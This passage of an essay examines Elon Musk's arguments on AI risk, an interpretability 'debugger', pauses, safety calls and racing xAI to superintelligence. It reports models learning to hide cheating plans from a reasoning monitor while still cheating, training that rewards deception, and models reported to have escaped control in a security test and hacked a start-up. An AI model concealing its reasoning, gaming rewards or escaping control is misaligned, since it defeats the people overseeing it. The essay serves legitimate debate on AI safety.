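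Deception, unlike a wrong answer about Texas, may not be a bug in Musk's sense. If training rewarded the false report about the engine, the model did what it had been trained to do, and there is no faulty line to fix. Engineers would first have to recognise the behaviour as bad and then change the training that produced it.

Mowshowitz suspects that Musk wants to use what he calls "The Most Forbidden Technique", which means training a model against the tool that reads its reasoning, though Musk didn't propose this in the interview. The model may then learn to reason in ways that the tool can't detect. OpenAI researchers reported a version of this in 2025, when a model penalised for writing down plans to cheat stopped writing them down but kept cheating. If engineers used the debugger only to find and repair bad training data or faulty rewards, the model would be less likely to learn to evade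 it.

The debugger is the most useful part of his February case, and it doesn't depend on curiosity. It also has to work while humans are still in charge. Patel asked what Musk was waiting for before he expanded this research a hundredfold. Musk started to say that xAI had several hundred people, then explained at length why he prefers "engineer" to "researcher". He didn't say how many were building the debugger.

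### Whether people could decide not to build it

The claim that nobody could control a superintelligence doesn't imply that anyone has to build one. Mowshowitz quotes this objection from Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks people should call for an international ban on developing superintelligent AI. Bensinger doesn't expect a ban by default, but he argues that people can make one more likely, for example by contacting their elected representatives, and that they have no better option.

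CursDeGuvernare's *Elon Musk, interviu* recalls that Musk signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4. But by July 2026 he was telling The Economist that "even if I wanted to stop it, I couldn't". He added that if there were a stop button, "we probably shouldn't press it", because the most likely outcome is abundance for everyone.

Musk may well be right about the first claim, that no single person could halt AI. His second claim, about what is desirable, is hard to defend given his own numbers. When the interviewer recalled his estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that killer robots wipe out humanity, Musk didn't lower it. With eight billion people alive, that risk amounts to 0.8 to 1.6 billion expected deaths.

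Delay could also mean more deaths, because about 60 million people die each year and an age of abundance might save many of them. If it would save them all, which is a very generous assumption, a ten-year pause would lead to 600 million deaths, or 7.5% of humanity. On these assumptions, pressing the button would still be right if researchers could use the ten years to cut the risk from 15% to less than 7.5%. Counting future generations would strengthen the case for a pause, while doubting that the time would be well spent would weaken it. Musk's answer to the interviewer, that the universe will die in the long run anyway, gives no reason to accept a much earlier end.

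He does think companies can restrain themselves a little. In July he proposed that the leading ones hold a call every few weeks to discuss safety (Fortune (2026)), with governments stepping in only if a company ignored serious concerns. By October he wanted the calls to be weekly, and he wanted each company to give its competitors a week's access to a new model before releasing it. If a competitor managed to design a nuclear bomb with the model, the company would have to fix it before release. This is a sensible idea, because competitors have the skill and motive to find faults. By proposing it, he also concedes that companies can agree to delay a model, although a week is very short.

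The proposed check shortly before release may come too late, because it does not address what a model does while its developer is still testing it. The day after Musk recorded the July interview, OpenAI revealed that it had lost control of some of its most advanced models during a security test and that they had hacked a start-up, MyJoyOnline reported.

### Whether he should build it first

In August Musk spoke to the staff of Cursor, a maker of AI coding software that SpaceX had just bought for $60 billion. According to five anonymous insiders cited by The Information, whose report is relayed in *Not ‘Used to Losing’* (Pearl, 2026), he told them that AI was sure to become too advanced for humanity to control, so SpaceX had to build it before other companies did. He also said that xAI had fallen behind and that he wasn't used to losing.

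Pearl suggests that this would worry anyone who doesn't trust Musk alone to control the technology. But on Musk's premises, the winner wouldn't control it for long. Winning would at most let xAI choose the values of the first superintelligence. That would justify a race only if xAI chose better values than its rivals would, the first system shaped or restrained later ones, and the harm from the race didn't outweigh the benefit of those better values.

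The last condition can easily fail. Suppose, for illustration, that xAI has a 20% chance of finishing first, and that the future has a 90% chance of going well if xAI wins and an 85% chance if a rival does. Joining the race then raises the chance of a good future by 0.2 × 5, or one percentage point. If adding a serious competitor makes every company hurry, and this lowers that chance by two points whoever wins, the world would be safer if xAI had stayed out.

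Musk has supplied the best evidence that founding a competitor can speed up AI development. He told The Economist that he had helped to create OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, that Anthropic then split off from OpenAI, and that this had accelerated AI, "which wasn't really my intention". He concluded that one could be sad about it or "join the club" (*Elon Musk on AI*). Someone else might have concluded that founding another competitor would accelerate AI again.

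His advantage in values is also doubtful. By his own account, Anthropic was leading the field in July, and in October he said that everyone he had met there was "very nice and conscientious". He added that his "evil detector" wasn't perfect, and he has said that good intentions don't remove the risk. But if he trusts Anthropic's staff, he needs another reason to overtake them, and xAI's small safety staff and failing grade don't provide one. He could still argue that Anthropic will choose the wrong values despite its good intentions, but that argument depends on his claim that truth and curiosity are the right ones.

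When Patel pressed him on whether Grok would really care about human consciousness, Musk said that "at least if you try, it's better than not trying". That is reasonable if a superintelligence is coming regardless and the only alternative is to give its values no thought. But other people are pursuing alternatives, including AI that accepts correction, Bengio's predictor without goals, and a ban. A company near the front, even in second place, could test its rivals' models and join the safety calls Musk proposes, so his argument for taking part in the race is stronger than his argument for winning it.
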